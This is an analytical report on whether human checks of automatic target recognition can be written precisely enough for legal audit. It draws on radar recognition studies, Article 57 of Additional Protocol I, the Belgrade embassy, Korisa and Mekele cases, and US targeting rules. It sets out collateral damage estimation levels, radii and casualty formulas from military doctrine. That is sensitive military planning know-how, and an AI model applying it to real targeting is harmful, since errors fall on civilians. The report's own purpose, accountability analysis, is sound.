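# Whether human verification of automatic target recognition can be specified precisely enough for a legal audit

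## What the software does, what the law asks and what an auditor needs

Automatic target recognition (ATR) is software that searches sensor data, such as radar returns or video, for objects of military interest and classifies them by type. Engineers have worked on it for about half a century, and armed forces now use related software to propose targets in war. International humanitarian law (IHL), also called the law of war or the law of armed conflict, requires people to verify before an attack that they may lawfully strike the target. It is difficult to show afterwards that they did, because a commander's report that a human reviewed the machine's proposal can be true even if the reviewer only glanced at a screen. Negotiators, defense ministries and legislators therefore have to work out whether a rule can require an independent human check of the machine's identification in words exact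 enough for an outsider to establish, months later, whether anyone carried it out.

### From radar echo to label

Suppose a drone flies past a parked truck at night and records the radar echoes. A computer combines the echoes into a grainy picture using synthetic aperture radar (SAR), which works in darkness and through cloud. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (Zhou, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the classical three-stage design, which Lincoln Laboratory in the United States proposed in 1993. The first stage discards the parts of the scene that plainly hold nothing and keeps candidate patches. The second separates real objects from clutter, meaning echoes from trees, walls or rough ground. The third assigns each remaining object to a type.

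In current systems, a neural network trained on labeled images usually does the last step. The network computes a raw number for each type on its list, and a formula called softmax turns those numbers into shares. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (2025) explains that softmax raises the constant *e* to the power of each number and divides each result by the sum of the results. If the raw numbers are 4 for "tank", 2 for "truck" and 1 for "bus", the shares are about 84%, 11% and 4%. The operator sees "tank, 84%", where 84% is the confidence score.

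The shares always add up to 100% across the list, so this basic design labels a vehicle that is not on the list as something that is. The formula also doesn't ensure that answers scored at 84% are right 84% of the time. A system is called calibrated when its scores match its actual accuracy, and modern networks tend to be overconfident, according to Penso (2025), in *Confidence Calibration of Deep Learning Systems*. In one test on telling vehicles from animals in 10,000 ordinary pictures, the network's scores were too close to 0 and 1 until the researchers corrected them. Penso works on medical images, where hospitals send low-confidence cases to a physician. The danger he points to applies directly to target recognition, because a confident wrong answer skips human review.

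The software can make two kinds of error. A false positive is an object it wrongly labels as a target. A missed target is a real target that it fails to detect or classifies as something harmless. Lowering the alert threshold reduces misses but adds false positives. How much either error matters depends on how many real targets are in the scene.

The software's error rate depends heavily on where it is used. For *ATRNet-STAR*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) collected drone radar images of 40 civilian vehicle models in five kinds of terrain and at four viewing angles. The best networks identified the vehicle model correctly about 96% of the time when training and test images came from the same mix of conditions. All ten networks tested scored between 13% and 34% when they were trained on sandstone and bare soil and tested on city, factory and woodland scenes.

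Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, looked for the reason. He blanked out the vehicle in every image, trained a network on the background alone, and found that it still picked the right vehicle model 63% of the time on familiar scenes, where guessing would score 2.5%. Much of the apparent skill came from recognising the place. He then gave a network reference images of 30 models at the viewing angle of the test, and images of the other ten only from an angle 45 degrees away. It named the ten correctly in 9% of cases and assigned almost 90% of their images to one of the 30 models it knew at that angle. Shaya calls these confident misidentifications, though he counted only which label won and did not report the scores behind it. The vehicles were civilian and most of the tests used a single type of network, so the exact figures will not transfer to a fielded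 military system, though the pattern probably will. Safaei, VS and colleagues (2022), two of whom worked at the US Army Research Laboratory, had already noted in *Open-Set Automatic Target Recognition* that recognition software built for a fixed list of types copes badly with unknown ones. A person who looks only at the label cannot tell that the reference library had no images of that vehicle, or none from that angle.

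### Where a person enters

ATR is a component, and the consequences of its mistakes depend on the system around it. An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. A person switches it on and may supervise it, with the ability to stop it. An AI decision support system proposes or ranks targets, and a person then decides whether to attack. Either may contain ATR, though an autonomous weapon need not use AI, and some definitions include landmines.

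*Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* (Blanchard and Bruun, 2025) compares the effects of a false identification in the two kinds of system. In an autonomous weapon, it can lead directly to a strike. In a decision support system, it does harm only if someone acts on it, so that person is a safeguard if they examine the output carefully enough. Blanchard and Bruun, who work at the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, warn that automation bias, the tendency of people to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny, can turn the decision-maker into a passive approver. They also note that an autonomous weapon works only during a mission, whereas decision support can shape the list of targets well before, when nobody is yet looking at a particular building or vehicle.

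The boundary affects what a treaty would cover. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law*, a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross, proposes treaty limits on weapons that select and engage targets by themselves and expressly excludes decision support tools. An officer who approves a machine-made list of targets at a desk therefore falls outside those limits, however little the officer checks it.

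### What the law asks

*Compliance with International Humanitarian Law* (Bruun, Bo and Goussac, 2023) sets out the two main duties and their sources in treaty and customary law. One is distinction, which requires the parties to a conflict to distinguish civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives, and to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. Civilians lose their protection only while they take a direct part in hostilities, and soldiers gain protection once they surrender or are put out of action by wounds or sickness.

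The law on precautions in attack requires the parties to take constant care to spare civilians. Anyone who plans or decides on an attack must do everything feasible, usually meaning practicable at the time, to verify that the target is lawful. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not lawful.

ATR can help establish whether an object is a tank, but whether it is a lawful target at that moment also depends on its use, context and protected status. An object is a military objective only if it makes an effective contribution to the enemy's military action and its destruction or capture offers a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Tanks, warships and military radars are military by nature, so recognizing one nearly settles whether it is a lawful target. But a burnt-out tank can still be recognized as a tank even though destroying it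 may offer no military advantage. An armored ambulance may have the same hull as a troop carrier, and the red cross painted on its side does not show up in a radar image.

For most other objects the gap is wide. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian vehicle that an army requisitions to carry soldiers to the front. The vehicle is a military objective for as long as that use lasts, but its shape does not change. Utility trucks that enemy soldiers have taken over look like the trucks in which civilians flee. A person's status can change within seconds, and a soldier who lays down a rifle to surrender may resemble, in sensor data, one who is about to shoulder it.

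In a chapter on deep learning and target recognition written around 2019, the legal scholar Hughes concluded that such software cannot comprehend context and can appear to work as intended when it does not. The first conclusion is less true now, because a current model can process a written intelligence report along with the image. But the model still depends on the information it is given, and often neither the report nor the image contains the deciding fact, such as who is riding in the truck that morning.

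### Who audits, and with what questions

A legal audit here means a review in which someone outside the decision compares records of what people did with what a rule required. Several kinds of official may carry one out, at different times and with different material. A weapons reviewer examines a new weapon before it enters service. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty supplementing the Geneva Conventions, requires its parties to do this review. The reviewer has test results and design documents but no actual strike to examine. Hughes argues that deep learning makes even this review hard, because the reviewer cannot follow how the algorithm reaches its output. A command investigation begins after a particular incident, while logs and memories are fresh, and is usually run by officers of the same armed force. An inspector general, who works outside the ordinary chain of command,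 can sample many strikes at once and check whether a unit follows its own procedures.

A court reviews an attack last, often years later, and tries one accused person. In its 2003 judgment on Stanislav Galić, who commanded the Bosnian Serb forces around Sarajevo, the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia held that when a victim's status was in doubt, prosecutors had to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant. Such a test depends on what the attacker knew at the time. If no one kept the image, the score and the intelligence that the approver saw, the court has to reconstruct them from testimony.

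All of these reviewers need a rule to specify who checks, what they check, what information they check it against, how certain they must be, and what record proves the check took place. Two made-up rules can be compared on these five points. The first reads "Exercise care in confirming the target." The second reads "Before approval, two analysts each record a source for the identification."

| Audit question | "Exercise care" | "Two analysts each record a source" |
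|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Not stated | Two analysts |
| What do they check? | "The target", in an unstated respect | The identification, not the lawfulness of the attack |
| Against what information? | Not stated | One source each, possibly the same one |
| To what certainty? | "Care" | Not stated |
| What record proves it? | None | Two written entries |

Under the first rule, an inspector has to decide what standard to apply and can find fault only with gross neglect. Under the second, the inspector can count the entries in the file and determine within minutes whether the unit complied.

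The unit may have complied with the rule without making an independent check. Both analysts may have cited the same drone video, or one may have cited the software's label and the other a report that repeats it. A check is independent only if its errors do not stem from the same data, software or person as the first assessment, and the rule does not require that. Nor does it specify how sure the analysts must be. The law offers little help on that point. On the related ban on attacks not directed at a specific military objective, Hughes found nothing in the official commentary or the case law about how much confidence an attacker needs. Two analysts could also correctly identify a truck, record two excellent sources, and still send a strike against a family.

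Shaya's radar study contains a narrower rule that is easier to audit. The angle from which a sensor took an image is always known, so software can compute how far it lies from the nearest reference image of each candidate vehicle and pass the case to an analyst when the gap is large. Once someone sets the number of degrees, an auditor can tell from a log whether the handover took place, but not whether the analyst then did anything useful.

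### Two starting points

Many military lawyers would regard the vagueness of "exercise care" as its merit. Bruun and her colleagues, reporting on a 2022 workshop of 27 legal experts, say one reason to keep people in these decisions is that some rules require judgments no one can translate into technical indicators. A fixed procedure fits the situation its drafter had in mind. Under a two-source rule, a headquarters with a day to spare and five sensors could stop at two, even though checking more would make nearby civilians safer. A patrol under fire with one camera could not comply at all. Open wording requires more of those who can do more, and it allows commanders to be judged by the circumstances they were actually in. On this view, a checklist also encourages people to complete it and stop thinking.

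Those who hold the opposing view argue that if a duty's content changes with every circumstance, almost any account given afterwards will fit it, and two honest reviewers can reach opposite findings on the same evidence. Hardly anyone can then establish that the protection owed to civilians was breached, and careful commanders cannot prove that they did enough. Software makes this problem worse because wrong labels look exactly like right ones and can arrive faster than people can examine them. The amount of checking behind each approval therefore becomes the most important fact to know.

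The ICRC holds part of each position. It maintains that no formula can wholly capture who is a combatant or what is a military objective, but it also wants treaty limits on the types of target an autonomous weapon may engage and on the duration, area and scale of its operation. An inspector could check all of these limits against a log. Fixing the conditions and leaving the judgment to people makes sense when little judgment remains, as with a warship on the open sea. It helps much less with the requisitioned truck, because the lawfulness of attacking it depends almost entirely on the judgment left to people.

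## Article 57 of Additional Protocol I: "everything feasible to verify"

The duty to verify a target took its present form in 1977, in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Under paragraph 2(a)(i), the people who plan an attack or decide on it must do "everything feasible" to check that the target is a military objective and not a civilian, a civilian object or something under special protection, such as a hospital. They must also do everything feasible to verify that no other rule in the Protocol prohibits the attack.

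The clause does not specify a number of checkers or mention a second opinion. It also does not contain the word "human", so some military lawyers conclude that Article 57 prescribes an analysis, which a weapon might one day carry out as well as a person. The ICRC disagrees, holding that people must determine whether an attack is lawful and cannot delegate that to a machine. It adds that a commander cannot excuse a missing check by citing the speed of an autonomous weapon if another weapon would have left time for it.

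The duty to call off an attack in Article 57(2)(b) applies if the target turns out to be the wrong one or the attack threatens excessive harm to civilians, and it binds people further down the chain of command. *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities* (Quéguiner, 2006) gives the example of a tank driver ordered to destroy a bridge who sees that a crowd of fleeing civilians has taken refuge under it. The driver may not assume that the planners allowed for them, and must either hold his fire until they can leave or ask for confirmation of the order.

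Quéguiner, who was a legal adviser at the ICRC, also stresses that a commander can make a mistake without violating Article 57. Commanders must systematically use the most effective means reasonably available to them, and may attack only once all the information they have convinces them that the target is military. If they do so, the attack is lawful even if it hits a civilian building. A commander who bombs on mere suspicion breaks the law, and by Quéguiner's logic this holds even if the building turns out to be a barracks. An auditor can therefore learn little from the outcome of a strike and needs evidence of what people did beforehand.

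### Doubt, and who is bound

Two other articles deal with doubt. Under Article 50(1), an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian must treat that person as one. Under Article 52(3), an attacker who doubts whether the enemy is using a normally civilian object, such as a house, school or place of worship, for military action must presume that it is not. This rule would cover a baker's van but not a truck built for an army.

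Neither article sets a threshold for doubt. Read literally, they would protect a man if there were a one-in-a-hundred chance that he was a farmer. According to the ICRC's 1987 commentary on the Protocol, which comes close to that reading, planners must call for more information even in cases of slight doubt and, if necessary, order further reconnaissance. Several scholars think this standard is too high. When Britain ratified the Protocol in 1998, it declared that the presumption of civilian status for persons applies only when substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the information. The United States has long criticized the presumption for objects. In its recent position paper, the ICRC asks whether there are "sufficient indicators to warrant an attack", a test that allows some doubt but sets no numerical threshold.

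The United States signed the Protocol but never ratified it, and Israel never signed it, so the treaty binds neither. Both are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they believe the law requires them to. The ICRC's study of customary law includes the duty to verify and extends it to civil wars, where the treaty rules on precautions do not apply. American practice also reflects this duty. A 1976 US Air Force pamphlet contained the verification clause word for word, and during the 1991 Gulf War allied aircrews attacking in populated areas had orders not to release their bombs without positive identification of the target.

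The presumption for objects has weaker support. Many delegates at the drafting conference, including some who favored it, regarded it as new law, and even writers who defend it have concluded that it is not customary. Opponents fear that it encourages defenders to hide troops in civilian buildings. The disagreement matters less for verification than it seems to, because nobody claims that the law presumes doubtful objects to be military. An attacker in real doubt about a house still has to do everything feasible to find out whether it is a military objective.

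### How "feasible" came into the text

Older treaties contained only fragments of this duty. The Hague Regulations of 1907 required besieging armies to spare hospitals and cultural buildings "as far as possible". In 1971 the ICRC observed that scholars had long affirmed a duty to take precautions, but that no treaty expressed it precisely. The draft that the ICRC then put before the diplomatic conference of 1974–77 offered two wordings. One required planners to "ensure" that they had properly identified a target as military, and the other required them only to take "all reasonable steps" to ensure it. Read literally, "ensure" would have made every mistaken identification a violation.

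The delegates chose "everything feasible" over both wordings. They kept "reasonable" for paragraph 4, on operations at sea and in the air, and the ICRC commentary treats that word as slightly less demanding. Switzerland, Austria and Italy were among the states that criticized parts of the article as too vague. France objected to all of paragraph 2, though it later joined the Protocol.

When Britain signed the Protocol, its delegation understood "feasible" as everything practicable or practically possible in all the circumstances at the time, including those "relevant to the success of military operations". The ICRC commentary warned that this last phrase could leave the duty with little effect, since an attacker can nearly always say that checking would have put success at risk. When Britain ratified, it replaced the phrase with "humanitarian and military considerations". Canada, France,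 Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, Spain and several others made similar declarations.

The same definition appears in treaties on particular weapons, including the 1980 protocols on landmines and incendiary weapons. The 1996 revision of the landmine protocol adds examples of relevant circumstances, such as the availability of alternatives and the possibility of using fencing and warning signs. The United States prefers "practicable" to "feasible" and judges command decisions by whether they were reasonable.

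Britain's military manual takes the definition a step closer to something an auditor could use, with a list of factors that a commander should consider:

- the importance of the target and the urgency of the situation;
- intelligence about what the enemy uses the target for, and when;
- the characteristics of the target itself;
- the weapons available, with their range, accuracy and radius of effect;
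- terrain, weather and light;
- the presence of civilians nearby;
- the risk to the attacker's own troops under each option.

A. P. V. Rogers, a former head of the British Army's legal services, adds the number of staff available to process the information and the time they have. A log can record most of these facts, for example that a commander had forty minutes, one free drone and two analysts. Because the factors have no weights, the log would not show whether someone in that position should have used the second analyst.

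States don't have to buy better sensors, but a state that owns them has to use them where it reasonably can. As surveillance improves, an amount of checking that was once enough to make a strike lawful can become insufficient. An army that adopts target recognition software and has a second type of sensor available will find it harder to argue that cross-checking the software's label was not feasible.

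Verification is a harder problem when it would endanger the attacker's own forces. During NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia, pilots flew high to avoid anti-aircraft fire, and human rights organizations argued that this kept them from identifying targets accurately. Rogers accepts that aircrew need not risk their lives to look more closely. But he concludes that an attack should not go ahead if nobody can verify the target safely, civilians are in real danger as a result, and no friendly forces need immediate help. On this view, showing that verification was not feasible does not justify the strike.

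### The reasonable commander

Lawyers usually apply these rules by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the facts the real commander could have known at the time. An investigator may not use facts that came to light afterwards.

A postwar trial at Nuremberg shows the effect. The German general Lothar Rendulic had laid waste to the Norwegian province of Finnmark while retreating from the Soviet army. The judges acquitted him of wanton devastation because he believed the destruction was necessary, even though he may have been wrong.

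Ignorance is not a complete defense, however. Britain declared on ratification that commanders have to base their decisions on their assessment of information from all sources "reasonably available to them at the relevant time", and the ICRC uses almost the same words. The phrase covers information a commander could have obtained with reasonable effort as well as information the commander already had. The ICRC adds that the information must be kept up to date until the launch and, where feasible, during the attack, so instructions issued beforehand are never enough alone.

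For target recognition, it is hard to decide what information counts as available. An operator cannot see the gaps in the software's reference library, but the manufacturer may know of them, and the software could flag them. If the armed force could easily have put such a warning on the screen, there is a good argument that the information was reasonably available, at least to whoever approved the system for use. No tribunal has yet ruled on this.

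In *The Law of Targeting's Mechanisation and Objectivisation*, Vestner (2024) calls the reasonable commander a relatively subjective standard that leaves wide discretion to those who apply it. Software needs explicit parameters, so someone has to turn qualitative judgments into quantities before a machine can use them. Vestner expects the law to become more objective as a result, but the cases decided so far show that it is still far from objective.

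### Belgrade: every reviewer used the same data

In 2000 a committee advised the prosecutor of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia (ICTY) on whether to investigate NATO's bombing campaign. It described the duty to verify as "high but not absolute". Commanders must set up an effective system to gather and evaluate intelligence on targets, and must direct their forces to use the available technical means to identify them. Within those limits, commanders and aircrew have some discretion over which resources to use.

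The committee's most instructive case was the bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade on 7 May 1999, which killed three people and injured about fifteen. The CIA had chosen a Yugoslav arms procurement agency as a target and knew its street address. An intelligence officer looked for the building using two commercial city maps, dated 1989 and 1996, and a US government map from 1997. None of the maps showed the agency or gave the embassy's current position correctly. The officer estimated the agency's location with land navigation methods, which suit distant landmarks and give only an approximate position, and mistook the embassy for the agency.

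Several offices then reviewed the target by comparing the coordinates on the target sheet with a database into which an analyst had entered the same information, and the two agreed. The committee called this process circular. None of the databases contained the embassy's correct location, and nobody consulted anyone who might have known the building. Shortly before the strike, another intelligence officer suspected a mistake and tried to raise it, but the warning never reached anyone senior enough to stop the mission.

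The procedure would have satisfied a rule requiring three approvals and three signatures, but it lacked an independent check. The only person who came close to making one was working outside the formal process. Target recognition can easily reproduce this problem if the software's label goes into a database and the next analyst consults that database for confirmation.

The committee nevertheless recommended no investigation. The aircrew had received the wrong target, and the senior leaders had received wrong information from another agency. The CIA dismissed one officer and reprimanded six managers, and the United States agreed to pay $28 million to China and $4.5 million to the injured and the families of the dead. There was little basis for criminal charges, because the offence of unlawful attack requires intention or recklessness, and simple negligence is not enough.

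A week later NATO aircraft bombed the village of Korisa in Kosovo and killed as many as 87 civilians, most of them refugees. According to NATO, earlier intelligence had identified a military camp and command post there, and the pilot confirmed the target by sight before attacking. He saw the silhouettes of vehicles at half past eleven at night. They matched what he had been led to expect, but he could not tell from them whether civilians were sleeping nearby. The committee found the evidence contradictory and again recommended no investigation.

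The committee reached its result partly because it relied on public documents, generally assumed that NATO's press statements were reliable, and spoke to nobody who had directed or flown the missions. When the prosecutor's office asked NATO about specific incidents, NATO replied in general terms and did not address the questions. The committee also advised against judging precautions by a single incident, since measures that work in a very high percentage of cases are not necessarily inadequate because a few fail. Quéguiner cautions that a good overall record does not rule out finding a violation in a particular case. To calculate the success rate, an auditor would need the total number of strikes and a reliable count of the errors, and NATO gave the committee neither in a form it could check.

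### Sarajevo and Mekele: what a court does with missing proof

In *Prosecutor v. Stanislav Galić* (2003), a case about almost two years of sniping and shelling against civilians in Sarajevo, the ICTY trial judges had to explain what doubt means when a soldier is looking at a particular person. They listed clothing, activity, age and sex among the relevant clues, and held that nobody may attack a person when it is "not reasonable to believe" that the person is a combatant. This replaces the literal rule, under which any doubt protects the person, with one that an attacker can satisfy while still having doubts.

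Conviction requires more than a breach of that rule. Prosecutors must rule out any reasonable belief that the victim was a combatant and prove that the accused acted wilfully, which includes recklessness but not mere negligence. A soldier who checked carelessly may therefore have violated Article 57 without committing this crime, so an acquittal is poor evidence that anyone verified the target properly.

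States answer for breaches under a different standard, as the Eritrea-Ethiopia Claims Commission showed in 2004. The two countries set up this arbitration panel after their 1998–2000 war. One of Ethiopia's claims concerned 5 June 1998, when Eritrea sent four jets, one after another, to attack Mekele airport. The second dropped cluster bombs on or near the runway, and the third hit the area around the Ayder School, about seven kilometers from the airport. Ethiopia counted 53 civilians dead, including 12 schoolchildren, and 185 wounded.

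Eritrea admitted that the third jet had hit the neighborhood by accident but denied that the fourth had bombed it. The commissioners found that the fourth jet had bombed it too. Witnesses placed the two strikes an hour apart, and one person who saw the first became a casualty of the second. Video, hospital records and a news agency report from that day supported their accounts. Ethiopia argued that two such errors in a row were so unlikely that Eritrea must have meant to hit the school.

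The commissioners rejected this, because Eritrea had every reason to spend its few aircraft on the airfield from which a stronger air force threatened it. They considered whether ground crews had loaded the same wrong data into both jets' computerized aiming systems, or whether a pilot had released his bombs too early or aimed at the smoke from the previous attack. The award described the pilots and the people who programmed the computers as "utterly inexperienced".

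The Commission applied Article 57 as customary law, since Eritrea had not yet joined even the Geneva Conventions. It accepted that the airport was a lawful target and did not object to the choice of weapon. It also accepted Eritrea's need to use inexperienced crews, because the law does not require the impossible. But it found that Eritrea had failed to take all feasible precautions. Two of three bombing runs had missed their targets badly, which indicated "a lack of essential care".

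After the bombing, the deputy commander of Eritrea's air force questioned one pilot but not the other, and nobody inspected the aircraft or their computers. Eritrea refused to identify the pilots and produced no evidence that it had changed its training. The commissioners never saw the aiming data and could not determine why the bombs fell where they did. Because Eritrea had all the critical information or could have obtained it, they drew adverse inferences and held it liable.

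Eritrea's fault at Mekele was in how it delivered the bombs, since nobody disputed that an airport full of military aircraft was a proper target. The award still bears on verification because it concerns the same article and a computer whose settings no one preserved. NATO gave vague answers and the matter ended there, while Eritrea withheld its evidence and lost. Much of the difference comes from the forum, because a prosecutor's adviser needs grounds to pursue an individual for a crime, whereas the Commission was deciding a claim against a state. It could hold the state's silence against it, although it required clear and convincing evidence of a breach.

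### How sure must the attacker be?

None of these decisions contains a figure. In *Know Your Enemy*, a doctoral thesis at the University of Birmingham, Marchant (2019) argues that humanitarian law does not define a standard for the quality of intelligence behind an attack. She compared the United States, Britain and Germany using incidents of mistaken targeting. In her view, better technology has raised expectations of attackers but has not produced a clear standard that every state can follow. She also argues that nobody will be able to program a system to comply with the law without greater clarity about verification.

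Many lawyers regard the gap as deliberate. In a report that Marchant quotes, the ICRC explains that states wrote the rules on hostilities in general and often flexible terms so that they would fit all situations. The Israeli scholar Yoram Dinstein writes that no one can guarantee absolute certainty, and that the law requires diligence and good faith. A number would also invite abuse, because a staff officer who needs 80% to proceed has a strong incentive to write down 80%.

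Others set levels of certainty in words. Quéguiner's range from suspicion, which is never enough, to conviction, which a commander must reach. For an attack on a named individual, he requires definite knowledge of that person's name and function. He therefore doubts the legality of American strikes in Iraq in 2003 against leaders whom the military had located partly through their satellite phones, since tracing a phone does not establish who is holding it. Stating these levels as percentages would be the logical end of this approach. The best reason to take percentages seriously is Vestner's argument that any software that raises alerts already has a threshold, which an engineer will choose if the law and the commander do not.

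The probability that a truck is military depends on how common military trucks are in the area, as well as on the software's score. Suppose the software labels two trucks as military supply vehicles, each with a score of 70%. In the maker's tests, half of all trucks were military, and so were 70% of the trucks that received this score. A military truck was therefore 7/3 times as likely as a civilian one to get the score. If the first truck is in a desert where four trucks in five belong to the army, the odds that it is military are 4 to 1 before considering the score. Multiplying by 7/3 gives odds of about 9 to 1, or 90%. If the second is near a town market where one truck in twenty is military, the same calculation turns odds of 1 to 19 into about 1 to 8, or 11%.

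The operator sees 70% in both places. A rule that allows attacks on any score above 60% would allow both attacks, though the one near the market would hit a civilian vehicle about nine times in ten. A threshold of 80% applied to the corrected probability would stop that attack and permit the one in the desert. So a percentage threshold can work well when it applies to the corrected probability, but calculating that probability requires knowing the local mix of traffic, which in a war may be a guess.

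Suppose instead that good intelligence has brought the true probability that each truck is military to 70%, leaving a 30% chance that it is civilian. Any single threshold then treats the two trucks alike, even though a bomb near the market would also kill shoppers. The law deals with the shoppers separately, by banning attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive in relation to the military advantage.

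The two cases still differ in what else the attacker could do. In the desert, a drone might follow the truck for an hour with little difficulty, until it stops at a depot or a village. A commander with an idle drone who fires at 70% has probably breached Article 57, although almost nobody else is in danger. Near the market, the truck may disappear into side streets before anyone learns more. In that case, failing to look further is not a breach, but the commander still has to decide whether to attack on what is known. The treaty's open wording works better here than a percentage because it directs attention to the checks that were still possible.

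It does worse once no checks remain. If 70% confidence that the truck is military is the best anyone can achieve, Quéguiner's commander would hardly be convinced, and a 30% chance of killing a civilian driver looks like substantial doubt even on the British reading. A criminal court following Galić might still find that a reasonable person could have believed the truck was military. The committee's remark about percentages weighs against the attack, since a force that struck a hundred such trucks would hit about thirty civilian ones, and 70% is not a very high success rate.

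Letting the required certainty rise with the danger to civilians fits most people's intuitions about the market and the desert, but it brings back the vagueness, because someone has to decide how much each bystander raises the requirement. A commander could settle that beforehand by writing down the certainty required for each kind of place, and an auditor could then compare it with the log. Article 57 allows this but does not require it.

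### Article 57 and the five audit questions

Article 57 is most detailed about what people must check. For other questions, an auditor relies on declarations, commentary and a few decisions.

| Audit question | Text of the Protocol | What states, lawyers and tribunals have added |
|---|---|---|
| Who checks? | Those who plan or decide on the attack | No second person and no independent check; in Belgrade every reviewer relied on the same data |
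| What do they check? | That the target is military, is not civilian or specially protected, and that no rule of the Protocol prohibits the attack | Quéguiner adds the surroundings of the target, so that planners can estimate harm to civilians |
| Against what information? | No answer | All sources reasonably available at the time, according to Britain and the ICRC |
| To what certainty? | No level, but doubt counts in favor of civilian status | Readings of doubt from "slight" to "substantial"; reasonable belief in Galić |
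| What record proves it? | No duty to keep one | The Claims Commission held missing evidence against Eritrea; the committee on NATO's campaign let general answers stand |

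## United States military rules: some steps counted, the judgment left open

The United States is not a party to Additional Protocol I, but its armed forces have written their own detailed targeting rules, some of which are public. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration has rebranded the Department of War, has a manual on the law of war, an instruction with tables for predicting harm to civilians, and a directive on autonomous weapons. An auditor could check a log against the numbers in the instruction, but none of those numbers concerns whether the target is what the attacker thinks it is.

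### The Law of War Manual

Defense Department lawyers issued the Law of War Manual for all the armed services in June 2015. Its basic standard is that commanders must make decisions in good faith. They may attack on imperfect information if they honestly assess what is available at the time, and they must take feasible precautions. Like Article 57, the manual sets no numerical threshold for how sure a commander must be.

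Until 2023, the Defense Department's Law of War Manual said that customary law contains no presumption of civilian status for persons or objects. Scholars and some members of Congress objected, and in July 2023 the department replaced the passage. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected from attack unless the information available at the time indicates that it is a military objective.

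The old text already ruled out attacks on mere speculation, so the practical change may be small. But it gives an auditor a clearer starting point, because the file on a strike now has to contain information pointing to a military target. How strong that information must be is still open. The software scored the truck near the market at 70%, although the real chance that it was military was about 11%. An officer could argue in good faith that this score was enough information to displace the presumption.

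On autonomous weapons, the manual places the duties of distinction and proportionality on people and does not expect a weapon to make legal determinations. Anyone who relies on target recognition software therefore stays answerable for the attack. Gary Corn, a former deputy legal counsel to the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, told Lyngaas for CNN's *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI* in May 2026 that an investigator of a mistaken strike would ask whether it was reasonable to rely on the intelligence and, by extension, on the output of any AI system behind it. An investigator can answer that if they know how the software performs in that kind of terrain and what the commander knew about its performance, but the manual doesn't require anyone to record either.

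### Five levels and a formula

Collateral damage is unintended harm to people or objects that are not lawful targets. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), an instruction for all the services, is the fullest public account of how American forces predict it. The trade publication Defense Daily describes a newer edition as classified, and a Joint Chiefs of Staff (2026) course syllabus cites an edition of July 2024. The figures here come from the 2015 edition and may have changed.

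Before an attack, someone has to answer five questions:

1. Has anyone positively identified the target?
2. Are there civilians or protected objects within range of the weapon's effects?
3. Could a different weapon or method spare them and still do the job?
4. If not, how many civilian casualties will the attack probably cause?
5. Would the harm be excessive compared with the military advantage, and does a higher commander need to decide?

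Analysts work through the second, third and fourth questions in up to five levels. At each of the first four, they take a radius from a table of weapon effects, draw the area it covers around the target, and look for homes, schools and other civilian objects inside. If they find none, the estimate is "low" and they can stop. Otherwise they move to the next level, where tighter limits on the weapon usually allow a smaller radius.

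Level 1 uses one radius large enough for almost any American conventional weapon. Level 2 allows only guided weapons, and level 3 is for a particular warhead and fuze. At these three levels, the radius marks the distance beyond which a person standing in the open in a summer uniform has less than a 10% chance of a wound serious enough to need treatment at a medical facility. At level 4, a bomb dropped from an aircraft normally has to explode underground or inside the target building, so that the ground or the building absorbs the fragments. The remaining danger is that nearby buildings collapse on the people inside, so the threshold becomes 1% structural damage from the blast.

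The radius also allows for two errors, the distance between the aimpoint and where the weapon lands, and the distance between the target's recorded coordinates and its true position. Engineers express each error as the radius of a circle that covers 90% of cases, then square the two figures, add the squares and take the square root. If the weapon's error is 6 meters and the error in the coordinates is 8 meters, the combined error is 10 meters.

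Level 5 is a casualty estimate. For each building or open area that the weapon would affect, the analyst calculates:

casualties = (affected square feet ÷ 1,000) × people per 1,000 square feet × casualty factor

Suppose a three-story apartment block of 100 by 40 feet stands near the target. It has 12,000 square feet of floor space, and the analyst judges that a quarter of it, 3,000 square feet, lies within the radius. A table for the region might give one person per 1,000 square feet by day and four by night. The casualty factor is either 1.0 or 0.25, and the lower value applies to people indoors in the outer half of the radius. If the affected part of the block is entirely in that outer half, the estimate is 0.75 casualties by day, which the analyst rounds up to 1, and 3 by night.

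The analyst compares these results with the cutoff value, a number of civilian casualties set in the operation's rules of engagement. If the cutoff is 2, the estimate is "low" with the restriction "day attack only". If the estimate is above the cutoff at every time of day, the decision goes to the secretary of defense or the president, unless they have delegated it. The cutoff determines who may approve an attack. Even when the estimate is low, the commander must separately judge whether the harm would be excessive and the attack therefore unlawful.

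Much of this would leave good evidence. The worksheet contains every figure in the calculation, and analysts must record their assumptions in the electronic target folder, the file kept on a target throughout planning. Analysts must pass a course, five days long in the 2026 syllabus, and recertify if they go a year without making an estimate.

Satellite or aerial images should be no more than 90 days old. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's 2009 edition extended the limit to 180 days whenever there was no sign of change in the area. By 2015, the joint force commander or a formally designated representative had to approve that extension. An auditor can therefore check who approved it as well as the date of the image, but the drafters also weakened the rule on image age from a requirement to something commands "should" do.

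The method has large gaps, which the Joint Chiefs list. It doesn't account for unpredictable passing cars and pedestrians, weapon malfunctions or secondary explosions. Commanders don't need an estimate for tank guns, machine guns or most aircraft cannon. A forward observer or pilot short of time can make a rougher estimate verbally, and somebody should write it down for later review. The Joint Chiefs also warn commanders against treating the results as exact.

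### Why the numbers begin after identification

The Joint Chiefs could quantify this part of precautions because explosives behave in much the same way each time. Engineers can detonate a warhead on a test range, count the fragments, and use the results in later wars. They supplement the tests with combat observations and physics-based computer models. Population tables are cruder, but a school is usually full by day and empty at night, so an average is at least a sensible start.

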